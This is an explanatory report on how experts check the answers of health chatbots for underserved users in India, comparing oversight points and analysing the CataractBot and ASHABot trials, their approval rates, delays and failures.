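# Expert oversight of generative AI for underserved users: who should check the output, and when

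## What does it mean to keep an expert in the loop?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or speech on request. The text systems run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from a vast body of writing which words tend to follow others. They write fluently about medicine, farming and school subjects, and companies, hospitals and charities now offer them to people who can rarely consult a doctor or an agronomist. These people may benefit greatly from cheap answers, but they are poorly placed to notice errors. One response is expert-in-the-loop deployment, in which a person who knows the subject checks the model's output at some step and can change it. The choice of step determines what the user sees and how soon.

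### How a model answers from a knowledge base

A language model working alone answers from patterns learned in training, and nobody can trace an answer to a particular page. That is inadequate for a hospital, where the right advice is often local. For example, patients who have had surgery for cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens, ask when they can wash their hair. In Scotland, NHS Lothian's *Advice following Cataract Surgery* (2025) lets patients wash their hair as normal if they try to keep shampoo out of their eyes. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) records one doctor at an eye hospital in Bangalore approving a wait of ten days and another insisting on two weeks. A general model cannot determine from its training which surgeon treated the patient.

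The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation. The hospital gathers documents it trusts, its knowledge base, and software cuts them into short passages. A separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding, fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest, and gives them to the language model along with the question. Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues built the Bangalore hospital's WhatsApp chatbot this way (*CataractBot*, 2024). It retrieves three passages and returns "I don't know" if they don't contain the answer. The instructions to the model can be blunt. *When Patients Cut In* (2026), a study of cataract patients' conversations with a British telephone agent, reproduces the agent's prompt, which puts "ONLY" in capitals before "the knowledge base passages".

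This reduces invention but does not eliminate it. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, analysed the failures of one such system, a prototype for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android phone and draws on 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents. Some failures occur because the passage is missing. Even after pooling the results of seven search methods, Ren found no complete and specific passage for about one in ten of the Kenyan test questions. In other cases, the model uses the available passage poorly. The small model on the phone conveyed 28% of the key facts with retrieval and 33% without. The worst failure is a specific, confident answer that is wrong. Another model of the same size, given the same passages, gave a penicillin dose for syphilis of 250,000 units, about a tenth of the correct 2.4 million. Ren kept that model out of the app, although it was the more helpful of the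 two.

Larger commercial systems fail too. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, cites legal research tools with hallucination rates of up to 33% despite retrieval. A hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the source material does not support. The causes it lists include passages that match the topic but lack the needed fact, and documents that contradict each other. The Bangalore knowledge base contained such a contradiction on the hair-washing question. It included both doctors' advice, and Sachdeva and colleagues then saw the chatbot answer "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days".

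Each of those answers was faithful to its sources, so a high faithfulness score should not be very reassuring. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), every retrieval method scored about 0.9 out of 1 for faithfulness. The same model scored 0.978 with no passages, because a claim lowers the score only if it contradicts a passage.

### Weaker languages, and users with less to fall back on

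A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for building and testing a model, though it can still have many speakers. Kalika Bali, a linguist interviewed on a Microsoft Research podcast, gives the example of Gondi, which has around three million speakers in India. She attributes the shortage of data to the social and economic marginalisation of the people who speak such languages.

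Models tend to perform worse in languages where the shortage is greater. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, had more than 50 models translate English sentences into 29 languages and back, and scored how much of the meaning survived. A language's average score correlated strongly (0.86) with its share of a large public archive of web pages. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) describes the same pattern among 14 African languages, with Swahili at the top and Wolof near the bottom.

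Some models perform much worse in low-resource languages than in English, while others lose less. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on answering questions from a supplied passage, which is the last step of retrieval-augmented generation. Gemini-3.7-Flash, a leading commercial model, scored 87.9 out of 100 in English and 81.7 in eight low-resource languages of Southeast Asia. Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model small enough for modest hardware, fell from 71.9 to 37.9. The people who most need a model that runs offline on a cheap phone may therefore get the one that performs worst in their language. Speakers of these languages may also pay more, depending on the provider. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and Burkert and colleagues found that the same Khmer text can cost about six times as much with one provider's tokenizer as with another's.

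At Microsoft Research's June 2024 panel *Generative AI for Global Impact*, Tanuja Ganu, an engineering manager at Microsoft Research India, listed barriers including language, low-end phones, intermittent networks, cost, literacy and disability. A definition of underserved users that fits her list is people who have poor access to professionals, or whom the technology serves badly because of their language, literacy, income or connection.

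Underserved users are worse at catching errors because it is harder for them to check what a model tells them. A programmer can run bad code and see it fail, but a patient cannot safely test advice about a healing eye. She could look it up, ask somebody who knows or go back to the original document, but each of these is harder for her than for most people. The doctors whom Ramjee and colleagues interviewed saw about 50 patients a day, and patients had trouble reading their discharge papers because the operation had temporarily reduced their sight. In 12 of the 31 families in that trial, the patient had no smartphone or no WhatsApp, so a relative asked the questions. Knowing the language doesn't help much either. A Kannada speaker will spot bad Kannada at once, but can't tell from the language alone that a number of days is wrong.

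Recovering from bad advice is also harder for someone with no second adviser. In Microsoft Research's *Advancing AI to meet needs of the global majority*, Lakshmi Devi, a farmer in Bihar, recalls taking advice from neighbours and fertiliser dealers. "We weren't sure if they were telling us the right thing," she says, but she had to follow it anyway. Now she asks FarmerChat, an AI farming assistant, "and what it tells us, we use". Microsoft presents this as praise, and she does report better results in her fields, but she now depends on FarmerChat as she once depended on the neighbours and dealers.

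### Verifying, correcting, overriding

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to aviation, where a person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where a person authorises an action, and to machine learning, where people's responses become training data. In all these uses, a person helps produce, check or approve the machine's output. An expert in the loop has to meet a stricter requirement. On the Microsoft Research panel, Ganu described someone with the ability "to verify as well as override the responses", which takes both knowledge of the subject and authority over the system. Neither a clerk who can block a message but cannot judge it nor a nurse who sees a mistake but cannot override it would meet that requirement.

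An expert in the loop may verify, correct or override an output, or may only be informed of it. A doctor who reads the hair-washing answer and marks it right has verified it. If she changes ten days to two weeks, she has corrected it. She overrides the system when her decision prevails over the system's, whatever form that takes. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in such applications, defines override authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output. A doctor who only gets a copy of the conversation is informed, and the patient reads what the model wrote.

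Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define "in the loop" more strictly. They count a person as in the loop only as a "gate", when no output can take effect without that person's contribution. Someone who can step in while the system runs by default is a "switch", and is on the loop. Many who build these systems, including CataractBot's designers, say "in the loop" for both, and this looser usage is probably now standard. But the distinction matters when the expert is busy and does nothing, because the patient then gets no answer if the expert is a gate and the model's answer if the expert is a switch.

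Expert oversight doesn't help if the expert approves the output without really checking it. *LAAF* distinguishes substantive review, in which somebody examines the evidence, from ceremonial sign-off. It warns that substantive review turns into ceremonial sign-off when reviewers have too much to read or the text reads smoothly enough.

### One question, five points of oversight

Suppose a woman in Bangalore has had her operation and asks the hospital's chatbot, in Kannada, when she can wash her hair, and her surgeon's answer is two weeks. An expert might check at any of five points.

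The surgeon can check the **source material** before anyone asks a question, striking out "ten days" and leaving "two weeks". The patient then gets her reply within seconds, without a doctor having seen it. This takes expert time once per document instead of once per question, and it would have prevented the contradiction that Sachdeva and colleagues found. It doesn't stop a model from misreading a correct passage. Baum and Laux call this general kind of control "anticipatory", meaning that people set the limits beforehand and revise them in light of what happens.

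If the doctor checks the **output before release**, the patient at first sees either nothing or a note asking her to wait. She gets the answer when the doctor is free, which can take hours if the doctor is a surgeon in the operating theatre. A wrong answer reaches her only if the doctor misses it. But staff at the Bangalore hospital told Ramjee and colleagues that patients left waiting would phone repeatedly or search the web, where they may find advice that nobody has checked.

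That worry led the hospital to check the **output after release**. The patient gets a reply in seconds, with a question mark to show that it is unverified. The question mark later changes to a green tick, or to a red cross with a notice that a corrected answer will follow. By Baum and Laux's test, a correction is in time if the expert steps in before the output takes effect, however many minutes that takes. A patient planning her week loses nothing by waiting, but one who asked just before washing her hair may have already washed it when the correction arrives.

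The chatbot's designers had questions translated into English and the replies translated back, and the doctors worked only in English. The doctor therefore approves a text that is not quite the one the patient reads, and this would still be true if doctors checked replies before release.

Checking **only the exceptions** means that the system answers when it finds a suitable passage and otherwise passes the question to a person. If the knowledge base covers hair-washing, the patient gets an instant reply that no doctor will review. If it doesn't, she is told that a doctor will answer, and she waits. This is attractive because it reserves expert time for questions the documents don't cover, but it depends on the system deferring at the right times. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that this kind of monitoring needs a signal that separates a bad action from an unusual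 one. Ren's tenfold dosing error would have been hard to catch this way because the question was ordinary and the reply expressed no doubt.

Last, a doctor can read **a later sample** of conversations, say fifty every Friday. By then the patient has already had an instant reply, and in most cases she hears nothing more. If her conversation is in the sample and the reply was wrong, someone can call her, but the review mainly helps patients who ask later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls this "over the loop" review, and notes that it scales well but catches individual harm late.

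A hospital can combine these, and the same book recommends layering them by stakes. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), likewise wants oversight of automated decisions to be proportionate to risk, with more formal and robust processes where the risk is high. This is sound, but high stakes are not always a reason to hold an answer until an expert approves it. A question about hair can wait until the evening, but a sudden loss of vision is urgent, and NHS Lothian tells its patients to telephone about it. A chatbot that withheld the advice to call the hospital until a surgeon approved it would put the patient at risk by delaying the call.

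### The 2024 panel

Ganu's example on the panel avoids much of this trouble. Her team was building Shiksha copilot, an assistant that drafts lesson plans for teachers in Indian public schools, and had decided to start "with the teachers and not with the students first". The teacher is both the expert in the loop and an intermediary, meaning a trained person who uses the output on behalf of the children it is meant for. In the terms above, this is a check before release, but it need not add a delay, because a teacher has to read a plan anyway to teach from it. Ganu presented this as a first step and said the technology would "eventually" go to the students.

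Her colleague Sunayana Sitaram, who studies how well models work across languages, applied the same idea to evaluation. Developers increasingly use one language model to score another's answers, since human raters are slow and costly. Sitaram said that how well models do this depends on the language and on the quality being scored, such as factual accuracy or cultural fit. She said that the cases they score poorly "should ideally be left to a human", while models take on more of the rest under some human oversight. A model trained on little Kannada text, for example, is likely to judge Kannada answers poorly for much the same reason that it writes them poorly. Burkert and colleagues avoided this problem by ending their round trip in English, so that the judging models only compare English with English.

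Sitaram made it a condition that people keep revisiting the division of labour as the systems become more capable. On Burkert and colleagues' scale from 0 to 1, the average for ten low-resource languages rose from 0.33 for the earliest models they tested, from 2024, to 0.51 for those of mid-2026. The best recent models reach about 0.74, and the well-resourced languages stand at 0.85. Translating is a different skill from judging, so these figures don't show which languages to hand over, but the change is large enough that a division of labour drawn up in 2024 is a poor guide to where people are needed now.

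## How does a chatbot work when an expert checks every answer?

CataractBot, a chatbot for cataract patients at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, has had two trials, and its designers published detailed records of both. They wanted a doctor or a patient coordinator, who schedules operations, to check every answer about surgery, but they did not want patients to have to wait for the check. Patients therefore read the model's answer first and learn later whether an expert agrees with it.

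### From question to verdict

Patients and accompanying relatives write to CataractBot on WhatsApp in English, Hindi, Kannada, Tamil or Telugu. They can type, send a voice message or tap one of three suggested questions. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the system, first classifies the message as medical (a question about eye drops, for example), logistical (a question about insurance) or small talk (a greeting). Small talk gets a polite reply that nobody checks. For medical and logistical questions, the software retrieves passages from the hospital's knowledge base and GPT-4 writes an answer from them. Before launch, Ramjee and colleagues tuned this step with 153 questions that a doctor and a coordinator had collected from patients in a week. The two graded the answers, staff improved the documents, and the team went through this cycle three times.

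The reply arrives in about ten seconds, marked with a question mark. The system also sends each medical question to the surgeon who will operate on the patient, along with the answer, some details about the patient and references to the documents used. Logistical questions go to a coordinator. The system asks the surgeon, "Is the answer accurate and complete?" The surgeon can tap "Yes", "No" or "Send to Patient Coordinator". "Yes" adds a green tick to the reply and notifies the patient. "No" adds a red cross and prompts the surgeon for a correction.

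The designers meant the third button for logistical questions that GPT-4 had wrongly classified as medical, but doctors used it to hand simple medical questions, such as what to eat before surgery, to the coordinators. Sachdeva and colleagues examined 60 questions that experts had passed on as misclassified and found that GPT-4 had classified all 60 correctly. Delegating these questions may be a sensible use of a surgeon's time, but it means a green tick on a medical answer doesn't always come from a doctor.

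A doctor who taps "No" can type the correction in any form. In a demonstration in Ho and Jain's *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, a doctor corrects an answer about hair-washing with a "2" and a "w", and the patient receives a full sentence telling her to wait two weeks. GPT-4 writes that sentence from the patient's question, its own first answer and the doctor's note. The doctor doesn't see the sentence, because the designers wanted to spare doctors a second round of checking. Some experts told Ramjee and colleagues that they were unsure whether the system had understood them.

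GPT-4 usually understands the doctor's corrections. Sachdeva and colleagues checked a random sample of 60 and found that it had incorporated every one properly. But a sample of 60 can't rule out a failure rate of a few per cent, which is roughly what a later experiment found. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons from the same hospital group revise a model's drafts by giving it instructions. Five of the 134 instructions went wrong. For example, one doctor asked the model to remove the third sentence and it deleted the second. Such instructions are probably harder to follow than "2 w", but those surgeons could see each change highlighted and fix any mistakes. In CataractBot, the same mistake would reach the patient with a green tick on it. Showing the doctor the final text would take her a few seconds per correction, which seems worthwhile.

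Surgeons spend whole days in the operating theatre, where they rarely look at their phones. If the surgeon has not responded within three hours, the system also sends the question to an "escalation" doctor. If neither has responded after six hours, both get a reminder, and at 8 am, noon and 4 pm they get a list of all questions that have waited longer than six hours. The system does the same for coordinators. The escalation doctor may never have met the patient and so can often give only general advice.

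### How corrections enter the knowledge base

Every evening at eight, a senior cataract surgeon, called the "knowledge base expert", receives a spreadsheet of the day's corrected answers, decides which to keep and edits the wording where needed. At three in the morning, the software adds the chosen answers to a document that GPT-4 is instructed to prefer over the rest of the knowledge base. This is meant to spare doctors from making the same correction twice. Answers that apply to only one patient, such as the time of her operation, are left out. In the longer of the two trials, the knowledge base expert accepted 205 of 290 answers and edited about half of those.

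This is efficient, but a wrong entry in the knowledge base can mislead everyone who later asks the same question. During the first trial, the knowledge base expert approved a hospital phone number with an extra digit, and CataractBot gave it to three people before anyone fixed it.

Disagreements between doctors spread in the same way. When a second surgeon corrected the hair-washing advice that the first had approved, the knowledge base expert stored the correction without removing the original, so the knowledge base held both ten days and two weeks. After that, the answer depended on which passages the search retrieved, and each surgeon kept correcting it to his or her own preference. In this case, corrections meant to reduce the doctors' work added to it.

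Sometimes the knowledge base expert disagreed with the operating surgeon. When a relative asked about using a sewing machine after the operation, the surgeon advised waiting a month. The knowledge base expert changed this to "around 3 weeks" before storing it. Later families could then expect a different answer from the verified one this family had received, even though the operation was the same.

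Sachdeva and colleagues propose giving each surgeon a separate section of the knowledge base. Standard answers could have blanks for each surgeon to fill in, such as the number of days. This looks practical because the system already records which surgeon is operating on each patient. Each patient would get consistent advice, but two patients in the same waiting room might still get different advice, and every surgeon would have a section to maintain.

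Alternatively, the hospital could choose one answer. One surgeon told Sharma and colleagues that a hospital would want all its doctors to give the same date for the first check-up. A single answer also seems better for hair-washing, because NHS Lothian sets no waiting period, which suggests that the surgeons differ largely out of habit.

### Two trials in Bangalore

The pilot lasted eight weeks and involved 31 families, four doctors and two coordinators. The families sent 343 messages. Doctors approved 70% of the answers to medical questions without changes, and coordinators approved 59% of the logistical ones. In interviews, patients and relatives said they trusted the answers because a doctor had checked them, and one relative said that trust "only came when I saw the green tick mark". Four participants trusted the unverified answers less after seeing an expert correct one. This is a reasonable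 response to an answer that nobody has checked yet, although Ramjee and colleagues treat it as a drawback.

The larger deployment ran for 24 weeks, from December 2023 to May 2024. Coordinators signed up 550 people, and 318 of them sent at least one message. They sent 1,992 messages, of which 195 were small talk. Seven experts (five doctors and two coordinators) were responsible for checking the answers to the other 1,797. The counts below come from the journal article on the deployment, *Utility of an LLM-powered experts-in-the-loop chatbot* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025).

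| | Medical | Logistical |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,268 | 529 |
| CataractBot replied "I don't know" | 118 (9.3%) | 123 (23.3%) |
| Expert tapped "Yes" | 1,065 | 282 |
| Expert tapped "No" | 195 | 124 |
| No verdict | 8 | 123 |
| "Yes" as a share of all verdicts | 84.5% | 69.5% |
| "Yes" to an actual answer, as a share of all questions | 81.5% | 50.3% |

The last row leaves out 48 cases in which an expert marked CataractBot's "I don't know" as accurate and complete. That verdict may have been fair, but the person who asked still had no answer. CataractBot gave an answer that an expert then approved for only about half of the logistical questions.

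Sachdeva and colleagues report that the experts ignored 1.3% of medical questions and 25.1% of logistical ones. These include 18 questions whose answers an expert marked wrong. The people who had asked them saw a red cross but never received a correction.

Most of the neglected questions came in a surge the day before surgery, when families wanted to know what time to arrive. CataractBot had no access to the hospital's schedule, so it replied "I don't know", and people asked again or tapped one suggested question after another. The coordinators had little incentive to keep up, because they could not add an answer about one patient's appointment to the knowledge base to save themselves work later. A link to the schedule would have solved this problem, which more checking would not, but the designers had kept CataractBot away from patient records to protect privacy.

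### How long patients waited

Experts took 160 minutes on average to verify an answer. The typical wait was probably longer, because about 52% of medical questions and 69% of logistical ones went to a second expert, which happens only after three hours. When experts tapped "No" to reject an answer, they sent the correction less than two minutes later on average, so most of the delay came before an expert picked up their phone.

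Checking the answers took little expert time. A doctor in the pilot estimated 15 to 20 seconds per answer. At that rate, the seven experts would have spent at most ten hours in total on all 1,797 answers over 24 weeks. The surgeons in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues took 28 seconds for each draft that they could edit directly, and at that speed the checking would have taken 14 hours. Typing corrections on a phone and reviewing the evening spreadsheet would add to this, but the total would still be modest for a hospital that performs more than 50 cataract operations a day.

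The delay matters more for some questions than for others. Several people in the pilot said they were happy to wait and hardly noticed the time. But one relative, who had asked about eye drops the patient needed every two hours, pointed out that a check that took longer than that was useless. Others looked up the unverified answer on Google when they couldn't wait, although the instant reply was supposed to make this unnecessary.

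In the larger deployment, experts eventually rejected about one in nine answers other than "I don't know". Patients had those answers for more than two and a half hours on average before the red cross appeared. Few of them seem to have been dangerous. About two-thirds of the medical corrections added missing information, and fewer than 8% corrected a fact. Some of these factual corrections reflected a surgeon's preference, as when CataractBot told a patient to keep to a normal diet and the doctor advised against oily food. But the researchers had only the message logs, so they couldn't tell whether anyone acted on a wrong answer before the correction arrived.

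### What the approval rate measures

The share of answers that experts marked accurate and complete rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the rise to the growing knowledge base. That may well explain much of it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the answers were judged by the same experts whose checking is in question.

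A busy surgeon has a reason to be lenient, because "Yes" takes one tap and "No" requires typing a correction. In the later experiment, one surgeon admitted leaving a draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". It told patients to wait one week before washing their hair, and he would have said two. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In CataractBot, his "Yes" would have counted as evidence that the answer was accurate. Surgeons can also be too strict and reject a sound answer because it differs from their own habits. The approval rate therefore measures how often a particular surgeon was willing to accept an answer.

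The knowledge base grew, which could explain the rise in approval over time, but the experts may also have become more lenient, or the mix of questions may have changed. The share of "I don't know" replies, which doesn't depend on the experts' opinions, fell by 7.8 percentage points, as it should if the knowledge base was filling its gaps. That fall can account for less than half of the rise in approval. The rest could come from fuller answers or more lenient marking. A doctor in the pilot said that the answers had improved and that "I am mostly just saying yes", which fits both explanations.

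The study had no control group, as Sachdeva and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether patients were better informed than they would have been with a leaflet or a telephone line. A single researcher classified the messages and corrections. The authors declare a potential conflict of interest for everyone at Microsoft Research India and the hospital, and one of the authors was the knowledge base expert in the pilot.

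The researchers found hallucinations in only five answers, or 0.3%, but they counted only information that was absent from the retrieved documents. In one of the five, a patient wrote "Reports?" and CataractBot replied that the surgical team already had the test reports. The phone number with the extra digit did not count, because it was in the knowledge base.

Sharma and colleagues tested quality more independently. They took 144 common questions from the CataractBot deployment and had surgeons answer each one in three ways: from scratch, by editing a draft from GPT-4o (a later OpenAI model), and by telling the model how to change its draft. Two other surgeons then rated each answer without knowing how it had been produced. The answers that began as drafts scored higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than those written from scratch. Raters judged 14 of the answers written from scratch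 to be harmful, compared with 7 of the edited drafts and 5 of those revised by instruction. The surgeons left 76% of the drafts in the editing condition unchanged, so the model's own drafts account for much of the improvement.

This is encouraging, but the study did not test CataractBot. The drafts were generic and did not reflect Indian practice. Some contained plain errors, including a claim that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery and an instruction to fast for six hours when two would be enough. The surgeons' own answers were about a quarter as long as the drafts, which probably lowered their scores for completeness. Surgeons typing answers for a study may write less than they would tell a patient in person.

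The experiment also shows that the time saving comes from answers that surgeons approve without changes. They took 52 seconds to write an answer from scratch, but 85 seconds to revise a draft by instruction, the method closest to CataractBot's. Checking a model's answers therefore saves expert time only if the expert can approve most of them unchanged, which gives experts who know this another reason to approve.

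### Who used it

Of the 318 users in CataractBot's larger deployment, 268 chose English, and 87% of the messages were in English. Among those who gave their education, three in four had a university degree. The approval rates are therefore mainly evidence about educated English speakers in a large city, rather than the people whom generative AI serves worst.

The system worked less well for the others. Problems with translation and transcription led to "I don't know" replies for 19% of the questions in Indian languages and 27% of the voice messages. In the pilot, a researcher signed users up in person, and patients who chose an Indian language sent most of their questions by voice. One relative said his father could use the chatbot without help because it worked in Tamil. In the larger deployment, where busy coordinators explained the system, only 94 of 1,992 messages were spoken. The team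 has since started using a GPT model for translation because it can take context into account. Ho and Jain describe a standard translation tool that turned Antara, a contraceptive, into "Antarctica".

### Wider use and OncoBot

The code behind CataractBot is now an open-source framework called Build Your Own expert Bot. Other organisations can supply their own documents and experts and keep the same cycle of instant answer, check and correction. According to Ho and Jain, CataractBot has spread to three Sankara hospitals, in Bangalore, Hyderabad and Jaipur. Over 9 to 12 months, more than 3,000 patients asked it more than 10,000 questions, and more than 20 doctors checked the answers. These figures show that doctors will take part on a larger scale, but not whether the answers became more accurate or the waits shorter.

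The newer version also reuses answers. If a patient asks something close to an earlier question, CataractBot offers the answer that a doctor has already verified and asks whether it helps. This removes the wait and saves the doctor work, but the doctor has checked the answer only for the earlier question. Ramjee and colleagues had warned that a stored answer must match the new patient and the wording of the new question. It should also match the surgeon, because otherwise a patient whose surgeon recommends two weeks could receive another surgeon's recommendation of ten days as a verified answer.

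The framework also supports ASHABot, for community health workers, and OncoBot, for cancer patients. Microsoft's *HealthBots* lists Kasturba Medical College in Manipal as the partner for OncoBot, and Ho and Jain say the chatbot serves people having surgery for head and neck cancer. Neither source gives any results for it. A review by Jeong (2026) found only eight studies of language-model chatbots that hold extended conversations with cancer patients and their carers, and many of them reported little or nothing about safety risks.

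Answering first and checking later is harder to justify for cancer. Ramjee and colleagues chose cataract surgery partly because it is short and usually succeeds, and they suggested that a chatbot for cancer treatment might show patients only verified answers, despite the wait. BandhuCare, another Indian project, serves head and neck cancer patients, and its clinicians check the source material before the chatbot uses it. According to IIIT Hyderabad's *Between Appointments*, the chatbot answers only from this vetted material, with a second AI layer on top. Patients don't have to wait for a doctor, but the vetting can't catch mistakes the model makes in using the material.

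## What happens when experts see only the questions the model cannot answer?

India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), volunteer health workers who visit pregnant women, check on newborns and advise on vaccination and contraception. Each ASHA gets three or four weeks of initial training and serves about 1,000 people. When she doesn't know something, she can ask her supervisor, an auxiliary nurse midwife (ANM), who has 18 months of training and covers several villages. Many ASHAs hesitate to ask, because supervisors and doctors have scolded them for not knowing the basics.

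ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot for ASHAs, India's community health workers. Khushi Baby, a non-profit organisation in Rajasthan, and Microsoft Research built it on the framework behind CataractBot, in which an expert checks every answer. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues, 2024) describes a narrower check, in which supervisors see only the questions the chatbot cannot answer. If the chatbot finds an answer in its knowledge base, the ASHA gets it within seconds. If it replies "I don't know", it forwards the question to the ANMs, the nurse-midwives who supervise ASHAs, and later sends the ASHA an answer merged from their replies.

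### Why supervisors see only the gaps

The designers decided against having ANMs check every answer because ANMs are already overstretched, so this would not scale. ANMs are also not doctors, so the designers did not want to rely on any one of them, and asking several multiplies the work. In the field trial, ASHAs asked 1,612 clinical questions. Three replies to each would have come to 4,836, while the ANMs sent 788 messages in total. The gap is very wide, though it overstates the extra work a little because approving a draft is quicker than writing an answer.

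The team also kept the ASHAs' conversations from their supervisors, partly so that the ASHAs would feel free to ask questions. One ASHA said she could not openly ask a male doctor about vaginal discharge but could ask the chatbot.

The team first worked on the knowledge base to keep the number of forwarded questions down. It started with the government's seven-part ASHA training module and tested ASHABot on 197 questions that ASHAs often ask. ASHABot could not answer 76, so the team added documents on those topics and repeated the process twice.

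### What counts as a consensus

GPT-4 combines the ANMs' replies once it has at least three that are relevant to the question. If the replies conflict, it keeps the version supported by the most ANMs. If there are too few relevant replies or the vote is tied, the system asks more ANMs.

A consensus answer can include a point that only one ANM made. In an example from Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues' conference slides (2025), five ANMs reply to a question about the side effects of Antara, a contraceptive injection. One writes "Nothing dont worry", another only says good morning, and the other three each mention different effects. The merged answer lists weight gain, dizziness and stomach pain, which only one ANM had mentioned. A mistake by that ANM would have gone into the answer too, because nobody else had addressed the point.

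The rule can also be too strict. One example in GPT-4's instructions concerns how much an ASHA is paid in connection with a sterilisation, and when. Four of five ANMs give the sum as 600 rupees, but two of those four say the payment takes one month and the other two say two months. GPT-4 is to reply only that there is no consensus, so the ASHA doesn't learn the sum either. Sending the agreed sum would have been more useful.

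Doctors on the research team approve anything from the ANMs' replies before it enters the knowledge base, so a doctor has seen every merged answer before later users can receive it automatically.

### Testing before launch

Most answers would go out unchecked, so quality control depended largely on accuracy tests before launch. In the pilot, Khushi Baby's field workers asked ASHABot 374 questions and judged its replies. It answered 299, of which the field workers marked 273 accurate and complete, 17 accurate but incomplete, and 9 inaccurate. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies between government-approved documents, for example over a dose, and the team corrected these.

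The other 75 replies were "I don't know", mostly because of faulty transcription or translation. In one case the software translated "ASHA", which is also the Hindi word for hope, as "hope". The team then gave GPT-4 the Hindi question alongside the English translation and added a small dictionary of words that the speech software transcribed incorrectly.

Two doctors also graded answers for accuracy, one giving 63 answers an average score of 94% and the other giving 100 answers an average of 85%. These percentages are average marks, not the share of answers that were accurate. The published averages and standard deviations are consistent with a three-point scale, where the lowest mark counts as 33%. If the doctors used that scale, the first marked 6 of the 63 answers inaccurate, and the second gave 5 of the 100 answers the lowest mark and 35 the middle mark.

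In a third test, a language model compared ASHABot's answers to 50 questions with answers that health workers had written independently. ASHABot scored 88% against a doctor's answers and 96% against an ANM's. The higher score doesn't make the ANM the better guide, because the scoring left out any answer that went beyond the reference, and a reference that contains less gives fewer chances to catch a mistake.

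Ramjee and colleagues treated scores of 85% or more as good enough to go ahead. That seems reasonable for CataractBot, but it is a low bar for a system in which five out of six answers get no further check from a supervisor.

### 107 days in Salumbar

The trial ran from May to August 2024 in Salumbar, a rural district of Rajasthan, with 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs. A field worker gave each group about 15 minutes of training and kept in touch by phone.

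| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages from ASHAs | 1,761 |
| Clinical questions among them | 1,612 |
| Questions ASHABot answered itself | 1,348 |
| Questions it forwarded to ANMs | 264 |
| Prompts it sent to ANMs | 6,915 |
| Prompts to which an ANM tapped "Yes" | 1,491 |
| Messages ANMs sent in reply | 788 |
| Consensus answers | 19 |

The ASHAs used the chatbot heavily, although one of them sent almost a third of the messages. For 245 of the 264 questions forwarded to experts (93%), the ASHA never got a consensus answer. ASHABot sent about 26 prompts per question to only 15 people, so it must have prompted most of them more than once. The plan to turn to additional ANMs when replies ran short therefore could not help much, because there was nobody left to ask.

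ANMs sent an average of 2.28 replies per question, fewer than the three the rule requires, but that average is high enough to suggest that more than 19 questions received three replies. Greetings, irrelevant replies and ties probably left some of those questions unresolved.

The consensus answers that arrived took 59 hours on average, compared with 160 minutes for a verdict from CataractBot's experts. There were 19 such answers and their times varied widely, so a few very late ones may have raised the average, and the typical wait may have been shorter. But Ramjee and colleagues found that by the time these answers came, the ASHAs had usually got an answer elsewhere, and they often overlooked the one from the ANMs.

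The ASHAs generally managed without it. An ASHA who gets "I don't know" at least knows that she must look further. One who asked about having given infants too much iron syrup got that reply and went to a community health officer (a nurse who supervises ANMs), who told her that an extra drop or two would do no harm. Another asked three times for a list of hospitals offering free treatment under a government scheme, then sent people to the two she knew.

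### Why the supervisors stayed silent

The simplest cause was that ANMs were already busy and had no incentive to do more. Nobody paid them for taking part, although Khushi Baby covered their mobile data through another project. They did not reply after 5 p.m. Some felt overwhelmed by the number of questions. One called many of them "silly" and thought ASHAs with years of experience should know such things, which is the judgement the ASHAs had feared.

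ASHABot produced part of this load. After each answer it suggests related questions, and 59% of the ASHAs' messages were taps on these suggestions. Ramjee and colleagues found that the suggestions often led to the more advanced medical questions, which ANMs had to look up. The designers had limited the ANMs' work by forwarding only questions ASHABot could not answer, but the suggestions made it easy for ASHAs to ask more of them.

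Others held back because they feared being judged. "Everyone will know that I don't know the answer," said one ANM, who worried about failing on a simple question. ANMs had learned in training that their replies would reach the ASHAs anonymously, but written replies leave a record, and some ANMs assumed that somebody would use it to evaluate them. Most ignored questions they couldn't answer rather than admit they didn't know. Limiting oversight to exceptions makes this worse, because the ANMs receive the questions that couldn't be answered from the official manuals. They also have to show what they know by answering without a draft, while surgeons using CataractBot mostly approve drafts.

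ASHABot also didn't tell ANMs whether their answers were right. It thanked them in the same words whether they had sent a correct answer, a wrong one or "I do not know". They asked to at least see what their colleagues had written. But a few said that pooling the replies made them feel less exposed, because no single ANM was responsible for the result.

Many questions also lacked the context needed for a safe answer. ASHAs asked about the dose of a medicine without saying whether it was for the mother or the baby. One ANM left unanswered a question about how long pregnant women can safely walk, because a woman with a high-risk pregnancy may need bed rest. In person, she would have asked whether the pregnancy was high-risk, but she could not ask the ASHA a follow-up question through ASHABot.

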